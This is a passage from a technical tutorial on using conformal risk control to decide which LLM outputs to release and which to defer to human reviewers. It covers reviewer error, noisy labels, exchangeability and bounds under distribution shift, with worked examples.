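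A low base error rate also doesn't guarantee that the score will identify the remaining errors. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 of 1,037 LSAT practice questions. A majority vote over five samples corrected 18 of these, and all five samples agreed on 92.8% of questions. An operator who deferred the other 7.2% would therefore have released at most 10 errors, or just under 1% of all questions. A score that identified every error could have met a 1% overall target by deferring only 1.7%.

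On a separate official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 made two errors and repeated both in all five samples. Agreement between samples cannot flag such errors, because they get a perfect agreement score. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* describes the leading models' errors as deterministic, but most of GPT-5's errors on the larger practice set were not. If a model did repeat every error, meeting a target below its base error rate would require deferring all the unanimous answers, which are nearly all of its output.

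### Requiring a minimum acceptance rate

Operators often have to limit reviews as well as errors. A clinic that can review 400 of every 1,000 notes needs an acceptance rate of at least 60%. With μ at 25% and a 5% accepted-error target, a perfect score would allow an acceptance rate of 79%, so the clinic could in principle meet both limits. In the worked example, however, Learn then Test accepts only 25%.

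*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xiaoli Yu and Jiamiao Liu, June 2026) certifies both demands together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method either returns no setting or returns one with an accepted error rate of at most α and an acceptance rate above the operator's minimum. It also gives a lower bound on the setting's utility, which is the value of the accepted outputs minus the cost of the deferred ones.

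The operator first lists the candidate settings. To test the accepted error rate, the method gives each deferred output a value of 0 and each accepted output its loss minus the target α. The accepted error rate is within the target when the average of these values is at most zero, so a setting passes if the average plus an empirical Bernstein margin is at most zero. The method checks the acceptance rate with an exact binomial bound. Among the settings that pass both tests, it picks the one with the highest certified utility. It divides δ among all the settings and tests, so the operator can compare settings in any order.

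This flexibility requires more data. With 999 calibration cases, 20 candidate settings and δ at 10%, part of the error margin is fixed at about 0.022. Each error-free accepted output contributes −0.05 to the sum, so even a setting with no errors has to accept more than 44% of inputs to pass. No setting in the worked example passes, so the method would report failure where Learn then Test accepts 25%.

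Yu and Liu tested the certificate on images, not LLM outputs. A model labelled every pixel in everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, and the loss was the share it got wrong. They required an average loss of at most 10% on accepted images and an acceptance rate of at least 10%. With 4,000 calibration images, the method found a setting in 29 of 30 random splits and accepted a median of 22.1% of images. All 29 settings met both requirements on the test images. A comparable method based on Hoeffding's bound never found a setting.

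On ImageNet, where three classifiers could return sets of possible labels, the certificate allowed acceptance rates of 27.5%, 80.5% and 82.9% at a 5% target. A well-designed Hoeffding method reached the same maximum rates but certified fewer of the stricter settings. The calibration set had 33,000 images, far more than most LLM operators could label. On ADE20K, another pixel-labelling dataset, the calibration set had only 1,500 images, fewer than the theorem requires, and the Hoeffding method's acceptance rates were 4.3 to 10.7 percentage points higher than the certificate's.

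A simpler approach may be enough for an LLM service that gives a single answer. Acceptance depends only on the scores, so an operator can measure the acceptance rate on thousands of unlabelled inputs and save the labelled cases for Learn then Test. With either approach, the acceptance rate can fall if the mix of inputs changes after calibration.

### When the system defers everything

Deferring every output is a valid result. It releases no errors but saves reviewers no work, and it means the target is out of reach with the current model, score and calibration data. This is most common with accepted-error targets. With an overall target and enough calibration cases, conformal risk control can usually accept at least a few outputs, unless too many wrong ones tie for the highest score.

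To find the cause, the operator can first check the minimum deferral. If reviewers would get more outputs than they can handle even with a perfect score, the operator needs a more accurate model, a looser target or more reviewers. If the minimum is manageable but the observed error rate is above the target at every threshold, the score is probably the problem. If the highest-scoring outputs have few errors but still fail the test, the operator probably needs more labels.

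The choice of method can also cause every output to be deferred. On TriviaQA, one of Wang and colleagues' two versions deferred everything for all four models at a 20% target, while the other accepted up to 39% of answers using the same data. They note that failing to certify a threshold does not show that it is unsafe. An operator who then loosens the target or switches methods should test the new choice on fresh labels.

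## Fallible reviewers and uncertain labels

The loss used so far assumes that reviewers correct every mistake. In the worked example, the system defers 599 outputs. If reviewers get 5% of these wrong, they add about 30 errors to the 49 that the system accepted, raising the overall error rate from 4.9% to 7.9%. Conformal risk control limits only the errors in the outputs that the system accepts, not those that reviewers make.

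To include reviewer errors in the loss, the operator has to find out how reviewers would handle every calibration case, including those that the system would accept. The loss on a case is then

L(λ) = W if s > λ, and V if s ≤ λ

where W is 1 if the model's output is wrong, V is 1 if the reviewer's final answer is wrong, and both are otherwise 0. The table applies this loss to the thresholds from earlier sections, for reviewers who get 5% of deferred cases wrong:

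| Accepted | Accepted errors | Deferred | Expected reviewer errors | Error rate of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49 | 599 | 30 | 7.90% |
| 300 | 14 | 699 | 35 | 4.90% |
| 250 | 7 | 749 | 37 | 4.45% |
| 200 | 4 | 799 | 40 | 4.40% |
| 150 | 2 | 849 | 42 | 4.45% |
| 0 | 0 | 999 | 50 | 5.00% |

Deferral reduces errors only where reviewers are more accurate than the model, so the error rate falls at first and then rises as the system defers more outputs. Between the rows for 200 and 150 accepted outputs, the system defers 50 more outputs, of which the model gets 4% wrong and reviewers get 5% wrong.

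As in the cascade of judges, the system's error rate is a weighted average. Here it averages the accepted error rate and the reviewers' error rate, so it is at most 5% if both of those are. An operator can certify the accepted error rate with Learn then Test, then run the same binomial test on a sample of reviewed cases. If the two tests split a 10% failure probability equally, each needs at least 59 error-free cases. If reviewers get 10% of cases wrong, the system's error rate is above 8% in every row of the table, and changing the threshold will not bring it down to 5%.

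### When a stricter threshold adds errors

Fallible reviewers break two assumptions of conformal risk control. Deferring every output no longer guarantees a low loss on each case, because a reviewer can get any case wrong. The loss can also rise with λ, because a reviewer can replace a deferred output that was correct with a wrong answer, raising the loss on that case from 0 to 1.

Angelopoulos and colleagues gave a counterexample to show how badly the rule can fail when losses rise, and Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, worked out its exact risk. At each of m thresholds, every case has a loss of 1 with probability p, drawn afresh for each threshold. A final, strictest threshold has no loss. The m thresholds are equally unsafe, but each has some probability q of passing on the calibration set by luck. The rule picks the lowest one that passes,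 so the expected loss is

p · (1 − (1 − q)^m)

Suppose p is 10%, the target is 5% and there are 99 calibration cases. A threshold passes if it has at most four errors, which happens about 2.5% of the time. With 100 such thresholds, the chance that at least one passes is 92%, and the expected loss is 9.2%. More calibration data solves the problem in this example, because with 999 cases each threshold has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of passing.

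Chance matters less in deferral than in this case. Each output's loss changes only once, when λ reaches its score, so neighbouring thresholds have nearly the same average loss.

The original repair, which replaces each loss with its highest value at the current or any stricter threshold, can work here. Every case that a reviewer would get wrong then counts as an error at all thresholds. If reviewers err on 5% of cases, these errors use up the whole 5% target and the system defers everything. If they err on 2%, these errors make up about 20 of the 999 calibration cases, which leaves room for 29 accepted errors that reviewers would have caught. Fallible reviewers still violate the premise about full deferral, but the risk can exceed the target by at most the probability that reviewer errors alone exceed the target in the pool of n + 1 cases. That probability is negligible in the 2% example.

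Aldirawi and colleagues keep the original loss and bound the excess instead. They assume that cases are independent draws from one distribution and that the operator fixes a list of m thresholds in advance. At the strictest threshold, only the average loss has to be within the target, so reviewers may make some mistakes. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

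√(ln(2m) / (2n)) + 1 / (2√(2n · ln(2m)))

With 100 thresholds, this is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases, 1.8 for 10,000 and 0.8 for 50,000. An operator with 1,000 cases and a 5% target gets no useful guarantee. With 10,000 cases, they could calibrate to 3.2% and keep the expected loss within 5%, as long as the reviewers' own error rate is also at most 3.2%. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the excess under this rule shrinks as slowly as √(ln m / n).

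Angelopoulos (2026) instead uses stability, which measures how much the loss on a case changes when that case is left out of the data used to set the threshold. His result for arbitrary bounded losses assumes independent cases and zero loss at the strictest threshold, so it requires perfect reviewers. In another result, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the cases need only be exchangeable, but the loss must change gradually with λ and its average must cross the target steeply. A 0-or-1 loss jumps as λ changes, so this result does not apply either.

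His argument for the accepted error rate carries over to reviewer errors if no scores tie. Each case's loss changes at most once, and by at most 1, so the excess is at most 2 · E[K] / (n + 1). Here K is again how far the threshold can move in the ranking when one case is removed. At a 5% target, this bound is nearly the same as the earlier one, but the reviewers' errors in the pool must also stay within the target. In the table above, K should be small because the error rate crosses 5% steeply, between 400 and 300 accepted outputs.

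### How accurate people are on deferred cases

A threshold on the model's confidence does not account for whether a person would do better, but research on learning to defer does. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed deferring selectively to a human decision-maker to improve a classifier's accuracy and fairness, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a way to train one model both to predict and to defer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, point out that such methods do not model how deferral affects the person's accuracy.

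To measure this effect, they asked 198 people whether there was an animal in each of 80 wildlife photographs that a model had deferred. They chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the model and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. Seeing the model's prediction lowered accuracy. On photographs the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% in the other conditions.

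Individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time on the full set of photographs. They were not the same people who reviewed the 80 test photographs, and those photographs were an artificial selection, but the gap in accuracy shows why an operator should measure reviewer accuracy on deferred cases. Photographs that were hard for people tended to be hard for the model too.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that deferral helped on a more typical LLM task. A Google DeepMind model checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual accuracy, and people rated the 280 on which it was least confident. The majority vote of the human raters was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the model. Deferral raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%, although this slightly overstates the gain because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold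 on the same sentences. The model's errors on the sentences left to it made up 6.5% of the full set, and the human raters' errors made up another 4.2%, which the usual loss would not have counted.

Showing raters the model's search results and evidence raised the system's accuracy to 91.3%. When raters also saw the model's verdict and confidence, they relied on the model too much. The benefit of evidence disappeared as raters gained practice, so a single measurement of reviewer accuracy can go out of date. Evidence may also help less on other tasks. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), tools that found supporting information made no significant difference to how accurately people judged AI answers.

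Deferring hard questions to people can increase errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested online participants on questions that included graduate-level science and detecting deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people were right 28.4% of the time, so deferring those questions to them would have increased errors. People's accuracy rose to 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. Across all the questions in the routing test, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9%, which limits the gain from even perfect routing. Specialists might have done better, but a general pool of reviewers would not be a safe fallback for hard questions like these.

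Deferral can also change which mistakes people make. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. In later cases, one group saw all of the AI's predictions, and the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of those likely to mislead. For the conditions with misleading predictions, the results were:

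| | No AI | Predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between no AI and deferral, but missed treatments increased significantly with deferral. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though the instructions said otherwise. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test this difference. If missed treatments do more harm, the loss should give them more weight.

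### Catching errors in a finished draft

People who review LLM outputs often start from a complete and plausible draft. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that, for each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error.

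In the worked example, 201 of the deferred outputs are wrong. To achieve a 5% reviewer error rate, reviewers must correct at least 171 (85%) of them without introducing errors into any of the 398 correct ones. If they missed 65%, the low end of the physicians' miss rate (13 in 20), about 131 errors would get through and the whole system's error rate would be 18%. Four drafts are too few to establish a typical miss rate, and reviewers who know that an output is doubtful may check it more carefully.

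Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. Those who received advice with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received correct advice.

Assistance can still help when it is accurate and easy to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that gave people citations as they checked whether court cases met legal requirements. The tool raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by more than 25%.

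Time savings are not guaranteed, however. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts an AI wrote for them. The system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that were never answered, which gave staff more to read. An operator should therefore measure the time per review as well as the number of deferred outputs. Reviewers could answer before seeing the draft, which would make their judgement more independent but take longer.

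### Conformal abstention: defining a correct answer

Calibration also assumes that someone knows which outputs are right. In practice, the labels may come from another model, a text-matching rule or a vote among annotators. The guarantee then limits the rate of outputs that this procedure marks as wrong. For example, *Trust or Escalate* targeted agreement with a human majority.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this problem in an early application of conformal risk control to LLM answers. The system either answers a question or abstains. Its confidence score is how many of ten extra sampled answers agree with the main one, as judged by the LLM itself. An answer is correct if it "matches" a reference answer, meaning the two are equivalent as responses to that question. For example, "London" can match "Paris"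 if the question asks for any European capital.

To automate this judgement, they gave each pair of answers a similarity score and counted the pair as a match if the score reached a threshold β. For TriviaQA, where answers are short, the score was the share of the reference answer's words that also appeared in the model's answer. A threshold of 0.5 made no mistakes on 100 hand-checked pairs. The same rule made 13 mistakes in 100 on Temporal Sequences, a set of scheduling puzzles with longer answers. The F1 score, a common alternative, made 45. They therefore had the LLM rate similarity on a scale of up to 10.

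A strict β rejects some right answers, and a loose one accepts some wrong ones, called false matches. The true error rate is at most the measured error rate plus the rate of false matches. Raising β can only reduce false matches, so conformal risk control can choose β to limit their rate. With 100 hand-checked pairs and a 5% limit, the rule allows four false matches, since (4 + 1)/101 is just under 5%. This gave β = 7 for the puzzles. On average over calibration samples, the true error rate could then be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one, so a 5% target for measured errors guarantees only that the true error rate is at most 10%.

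With Gemini Pro, a 10% target and 3,200 calibration puzzles, the system abstained on 11.2% of questions and had a measured overall error rate of 6.5%. When the score was the answer's total log-probability, it abstained on 21.9% and had an error rate of 8.4%. The two kinds of score performed similarly on TriviaQA. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) later proposed using one calibration set to jointly set the thresholds for abstaining and matching. Setting them jointly requires care, because loosening β lowers the measured error rate without correcting any answers.

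### How label errors change the true error rate

Suppose an automated judge passes a share a of wrong outputs as right and marks a share b of right outputs as wrong. If the system accepts a share p of inputs, and accepted errors make up a share e of all inputs, the measured error rate is

e · (1 − a) + (p − e) · b

In the worked example, the system accepts 400 outputs, of which the labels mark 49 as wrong. The true number depends on the judge:

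| Judge's mistakes on accepted outputs | True errors accepted | True overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 4.9% |
| Passes 20% of wrong outputs | 61 | 6.1% |
| Passes 50% of wrong outputs | 98 | 9.8% |
| Passes 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of right ones | 39 | 3.9% |

In the last row, false alarms outweigh missed errors, so the system is safer than it appears but defers more than it needs to. Operators cannot count on false alarms outweighing missed errors in practice. A judge's average accuracy is also a poor guide to safety, because only its mistakes on accepted outputs affect the error rate of released outputs. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model, it may pass the confident errors that the system is most likely to accept. A larger calibration set does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the error rate measured with the judge's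 labels, which can differ from the true error rate.

Human labels have errors too. If three annotators each misjudge 10% of outputs independently, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. On hard cases, annotators are likely to make the same mistakes, which makes voting less effective. Where annotators disagree for good reasons, the operator can use the share of annotators who reject an output as its loss. This loss lies between 0 and 1, and the guarantee then limits the average rate of rejection.

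Annotators should also label calibration cases without seeing the model's answer or an LLM's suggested label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested such suggestions with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but they moved annotators' labels towards the model's. When the model was scored against these labels, its F1 score (from 0 to 1) rose by as much as 0.56 on some categories. Reusing reviewers' decisions on deferred outputs for calibration can introduce the same bias.

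Hand-checking can limit the effect of label errors, as in conformal abstention. If an operator checks 99 random cases and sets the match threshold β so that none of them is a false match, false matches add at most 1 percentage point to the true error rate on average. The operator can then calibrate the confidence threshold to a 4% error rate to keep true accepted errors within 5% of all inputs.

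## What exchangeability requires and how deployment breaks it

Before deployment, an operator can fix the score, bound the loss and measure reviewers' mistakes. But exchangeability between the calibration cases and the deployment cases also depends on what happens after deployment begins.

Write Z₁, …, Zₙ for the calibration cases and Zₙ₊₁ for the next deployment case. They are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n + 1,

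(Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) and (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)) have the same joint distribution.

For two outputs that can each be right or wrong, exchangeability requires only that "right, then wrong" be as likely as "wrong, then right". Shafer and Vovk illustrate this with heads and tails.

### Exchangeable, independent and similar cases

Exchangeable cases all have the same distribution, but they can depend on one another. Suppose an urn holds 1,000 slips, one for each output from last month, and 50 of the outputs are wrong. Someone draws two slips without putting the first one back. The first is wrong with probability 5%. The second is wrong with probability 49/999 if the first was wrong and 50/999 if the first was right, so the draws are dependent. They are still exchangeable, because "wrong, then right" and "right, then wrong" each have a probability of about 4.75%.

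The dependence can be much stronger. Suppose a vendor tosses a coin once to decide whether a customer gets a model version that is wrong 2% of the time or one that is wrong 10% of the time. Before anyone sees an output, each case has a 6% chance of being wrong. After one error, the chance for the next case rises to 8.7%, because the customer probably has the worse version. The cases are exchangeable as long as the same version handles all of them, because any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable, a rule given in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues. If the vendor tosses the coin again after calibration, the next case still has a 6% chance of being wrong, but it is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases.

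Exchangeable cases don't have to look alike. One-line password questions and 40-page contracts are exchangeable if the operator draws calibration and deployment cases at random from the same pool. Two batches of nearly identical invoices may not be exchangeable, for example if a supplier starts including tax in a field that used to exclude it.

### What has to be exchangeable

The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues requires only that the cases' loss functions be exchangeable. With the 0-or-1 loss, a correct output has zero loss whether or not it is reviewed, so the guarantee on the overall error rate depends only on how often outputs are wrong and how high the wrong ones score. A change that only lowers the scores of correct outputs sends more of them to review but doesn't increase the error rate.

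A change in how the system produces outputs and scores can break exchangeability even if the inputs stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) studies two such changes. Quantization stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Temperature is a setting that divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers before they are turned into probabilities. If there are two possible answers and one leads by 1 in raw score, its probability is 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. With λ at 0.8, the system defers this answer at a temperature of 1 and accepts it at 0.5, although it is no more likely to be right.

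### Tickets from other months and other customers

Suppose a company uses an LLM to answer support tickets. If it randomly splits one month's tickets into a calibration set and a test set, the two sets are exchangeable by design. This holds even if a product launch halfway through the month changed what customers asked, because the random split spreads tickets from before and after the launch over both sets. Most of the experiments described so far used random splits, so they show that the method works when exchangeability holds, but they are not evidence that it holds in deployment.

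Calibrating a threshold on March's tickets and using it in April does not guarantee exchangeability, which holds only if the process that generates the tickets and what counts as a correct answer stay the same. A price rise on 1 April would break it, because answers that quote the old price would become wrong. Calibrating on the most recent weeks makes a large change less likely, but a rolling window does not establish exchangeability, as *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025) points out for financial data.

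Several tickets from one customer can break exchangeability even if nothing changes over time. Suppose the model gets every ticket wrong for 10% of customers and every ticket right for the rest. The operator calibrates on 19 tickets, the minimum for a 5% target. If all 19 come from one customer, there is a 90% chance that every answer is right and the system accepts everything. A ticket from a new customer then has a 10% chance of a wrong answer, so the expected error rate on new customers' tickets is about 9%. If the 19 tickets come from 19 different customers, the expected error rate is 4.4%.

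*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) describes a weaker condition, hierarchical exchangeability, that may still hold here. The groups (here customers) must be exchangeable with one another, and so must the cases within each group. If every group has one case, this is ordinary exchangeability. The company could therefore calibrate on one random ticket per customer, although a customer with 200 tickets would then count no more than a customer with one. For prediction sets, Lee and colleagues keep every case and give each group the same total weight. The margin for the next case then depends on the number of groups, so a 5% target needs at least 19 customers, however many tickets each has sent.

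Splitting tickets by month can leave the same customers on both sides of the split. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) split loan records by date, with the cut at the 80th percentile, and 75% of the loans had records on both sides. A test on April's tickets may therefore be of little use for predicting how the system will perform on customers who join in May. If the system will serve only existing customers, the overlap may be appropriate.

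### Changes to the model, prompt and documents

Chen and Li proved that a decoder that samples at random does not break exchangeability if the process stays the same. That process includes any clean-up, so if engineers regenerate calibration outputs that fail to parse, the deployed system has to do the same.

A silent model update breaks exchangeability, even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose the old version got 250 of 1,000 tickets wrong, and 49 of those wrong answers scored above λ. The new version gets only 150 wrong, but it is more confident, and 90 of its wrong answers score above λ. The share of all tickets that are wrong and score above λ rises from 4.9% to 9%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) notes that switching the model can break exchangeability even when the dataset stays the same. Operators who use a model through a vendor's interface may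 not know when it changes, so a fixed version number is worth having.

Like a new model, a new system prompt changes the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The size of the effect depends on the prompt. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a more formal wording left the scores close to the originals, while a request for step-by-step reasoning changed them even for correct answers. A new retrieval index, the collection of documents that the system searches before answering, changes what the model reads, so it can correct some answers and spoil others even if the tickets stay the same.

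Weekly fine-tuning on reviewers' corrections makes model changes routine. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that updates a clinical question-answering model every week on its own cases, under a contract that allows at most 5% of released answers to fail automatic checks. Each update changes both the answers and the confidence scores, so a threshold set before the update was calibrated for a model no longer in use.

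Recalibrating on the old cases can make this worse if the corrections included them. Suppose the model learns the right answers to most of the 999 calibration tickets and gets only 40 wrong. With a 5% target, conformal risk control would accept every output, even if the model gets 20% of new tickets wrong. *ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends freezing the updated scorer and collecting a fresh calibration set before deployment.

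### Calibrating on flagged cases

A company may already have labels for tickets that customers or staff flagged as possible mistakes, but calibrating on them violates exchangeability because ordinary deployment tickets are not selected that way. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) warns similarly about benchmarks made up of items chosen for their difficulty.

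A threshold calibrated on difficult cases is too strict but safe if the errors in those flagged cases are typical of all errors. Suppose 600 of 999 flagged answers are wrong, compared with 25% of all answers. With a 5% target, the threshold lets through 49 of the 600 wrong answers, or 8.2%. If it lets through the same share of all errors, the overall error rate is 2%, and reviewers get more work than necessary.

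But people flag only the errors they notice. Suppose half of all errors are subtle, nobody flags them, and they all score above λ. The system then accepts every subtle error, and these make up 12.5% of all tickets. It also accepts 8.2% of the obvious errors, which adds 1 percentage point, so accepted errors make up 13.5% of all tickets.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians usually classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. Here X is the input, and the label W records whether the model's output is wrong. *Shift Happens* (2021) lists covariate shift, prior probability shift (also called label shift), concept shift, and a category for other shifts. For deployed LLMs, the list should also include dependence over time and changes in scoring, which can occur while the joint distribution of X and W stays fixed.

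| Breach | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | The mix of X changes, but the chance of an error on a given X does not | More tickets arrive in a language the model handles badly |
| Frequency of correct answers (label shift) | The share of wrong outputs changes, but right and wrong outputs each come from the same kinds of input as before | A fault multiplies the kinds of ticket that the model already got wrong |
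| Relation between input and correctness (concept shift) | The chance of an error on a given X changes | A new refund policy makes old answers wrong |
| Scoring process | The same input and output get a different score | An engineer lowers the temperature used for scoring |
| Dependence over time | Cases close in time resemble each other more than distant ones | An outage produces a day of related tickets |

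Under label shift, the overall error rate changes in proportion to the base error rate if wrong outputs also keep the same distribution of scores. In the worked example, 49 of the 250 wrong outputs score above λ. If the base error rate rises from 25% to 40%, that share stays the same and the overall error rate rises from 4.9% to 7.8%.

Dependence over time does the most damage when the calibration period is short. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of tickets on a normal day and 60% during an outage, which happens on one day in twenty. The long-run error rate is 4.9%. An operator with a 3% target who calibrates on a single normal day would probably accept every output. Calibrating over many months would include outages in roughly the right proportion, though the errors would still be clustered. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) similarly finds that ordinary conformal prediction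 can keep a meaningful guarantee if the dependence between cases fades quickly enough as they get further apart.

Real deployments often break exchangeability in several of these ways at once. A model update can change both the answers and their scores, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that users adapt to earlier responses and that tools create feedback loops. Exchangeability also fails when users choose their inputs in response to the threshold λ, because the distribution of cases then depends on λ. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, and Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study this problem using the example of lending.

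### An example with routine and hard inputs

Suppose 80% of inputs are routine and 20% are hard. The system accepts 80% of the routine outputs and 40% of the hard ones. Accepted errors are 2% of routine inputs and 10% of hard inputs, so the overall error rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

which is within a 5% target. The table compares two changes, with the model and threshold fixed:

| | Hard inputs | Accepted errors, as a share of hard inputs | Acceptance rate | Overall error rate | Accepted error rate |
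|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 20% | 10% | 72% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| More hard inputs | 50% | 10% | 60% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Riskier hard inputs | 20% | 25% | 72% | 6.6% | 9.2% |

When the mix moves to 50/50, the model performs as well as before on each type of input, but the overall error rate rises above the target, as it does whenever hard inputs exceed 37.5% of the total. The share of outputs sent to reviewers also rises, from 28% to 40%, so the system appears more cautious even though it releases more errors.

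In the last row, the mix stays at 80/20 but hard inputs become riskier, perhaps because a rule that applies only to them has changed. The system misses its target once accepted errors exceed 17% of hard inputs. The inputs, scores and acceptance rate can look exactly as they did at calibration.

A shift can also be harmless. If hard inputs fell to 5% of the total, the cases would no longer be exchangeable, but the overall error rate would drop to 2.4%. Exchangeability is sufficient for the guarantee, but a system can meet its target without it.

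### Which breaches show without labels

An operator can detect a change in inputs without labels if they track a feature that changes, such as language, topic or length. Many changes in the scoring process alter the distribution of scores or appear in the system's configuration records. The operator can also use timestamps and customer IDs to identify cases that are likely to depend on one another. However, a change in the relation between input and correctness may not appear in any of this data.

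An operator who sees the mix of inputs change still can't determine the new error rate from that change alone. Suppose hard inputs rise from 20% to 25% and the operator has no new labels. If the error rate for each type of input is the same as before, the change is a covariate shift and the overall error rate is 4.0%.

The same mix also fits label shift. At calibration, hard inputs were 56% of the cases with accepted errors and 19% of all other cases. If those two shares are the same as before and only the frequency q of accepted errors has changed, then

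0.556q + 0.187(1 − q) = 0.25

which gives an overall error rate of 17%. Both explanations match the calibration data and the new mix, and only one of them is within a 5% target.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even someone who perfectly knows the old distribution of inputs and labels, and the new distribution of inputs, cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy without assumptions about the shift. Those assumptions must determine how labels now depend on inputs. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods that estimate performance without labels commonly assume that this relation has not changed. For the support desk, that would mean assuming that no price, policy or product had changed in a way that affects the answers.

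Reviewers label new outputs every day, but only those that the system defers. In the last row of the table, all the extra errors are in accepted outputs, so the reviewers' records could look normal for months while the overall error rate stood at 6.6%. Checking a random sample of accepted outputs as well would reveal the extra errors.

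## How far error rates rise under shift

A shift raises the overall error rate only if it puts more wrong outputs above the threshold λ. Suppose calibration cases come from a process P and deployment cases from a process Q. E_P(λ) is the share of all inputs under P that lead to a wrong output scoring above λ, and E_Q(λ) is the same share under Q. Conformal risk control keeps E_P at the chosen threshold at or below α on average, but the operator needs to know E_Q.

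The overall error rate in deployment, E_Q, never exceeds the base error rate in deployment, because accepted errors are a subset of all errors. Any tighter limit must account for how far Q is from P.

### Bounds based on total variation distance

The usual measure of shift is total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if no case could come from both. In the previous section's example, the share of hard inputs rose from 20% to 50% and nothing else changed, so the distance is 0.3.

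Chen and Li use this distance to bound the error rate for a threshold calibrated on P and used on Q. Let D be the largest value of E_Q(λ) − E_P(λ) over all thresholds. Then for every λ,

E_Q(λ) ≤ E_P(λ) + D

This includes whichever threshold the calibration data select. E_P at that threshold is at most α on average over calibration sets, so the expected error rate in deployment is at most α + D. And because "the output is wrong and scores above λ" is a single event, D cannot exceed the total variation distance. Together,

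expected error rate under Q ≤ α + D ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

The bound is nearly exact when the model is confidently wrong on the new cases. Suppose 3% of deployment inputs are of a kind that never appeared in calibration, and the model gets all of them wrong with high scores. An error rate of 5% then rises to 0.97 × 5% + 3% = 7.85%, just below the bound of 8%.

The total variation bound is loose when most of the changed cases are harmless. When the share of hard inputs rose from 20% to 50%, the bound for a 5% target was 35%, but the error rate rose only to 6%. Using D instead of the total variation distance gives a tighter bound. If the model gets 40% of hard inputs wrong, D is at most 0.3 × 40%, or 12 percentage points, and the bound falls to 17%. D also ignores right outputs, so if an update lowers only their scores, the total variation distance can be large while D is zero.

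The accepted error rate is more sensitive to shift. In the worst case, a shift of size ε replaces correct accepted outputs with wrong ones without changing the acceptance rate. At a fixed threshold with acceptance rate A under P, the accepted error rate can therefore rise by as much as ε/A. If a system accepts 25% of outputs, a shift of size 0.03 could raise its accepted error rate by 12 percentage points.

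### The original paper's bound

The preprint of *Conformal Risk Control* contains an earlier bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow each calibration case Z_i to have its own distribution and add up the distances between each of them and the deployment case:

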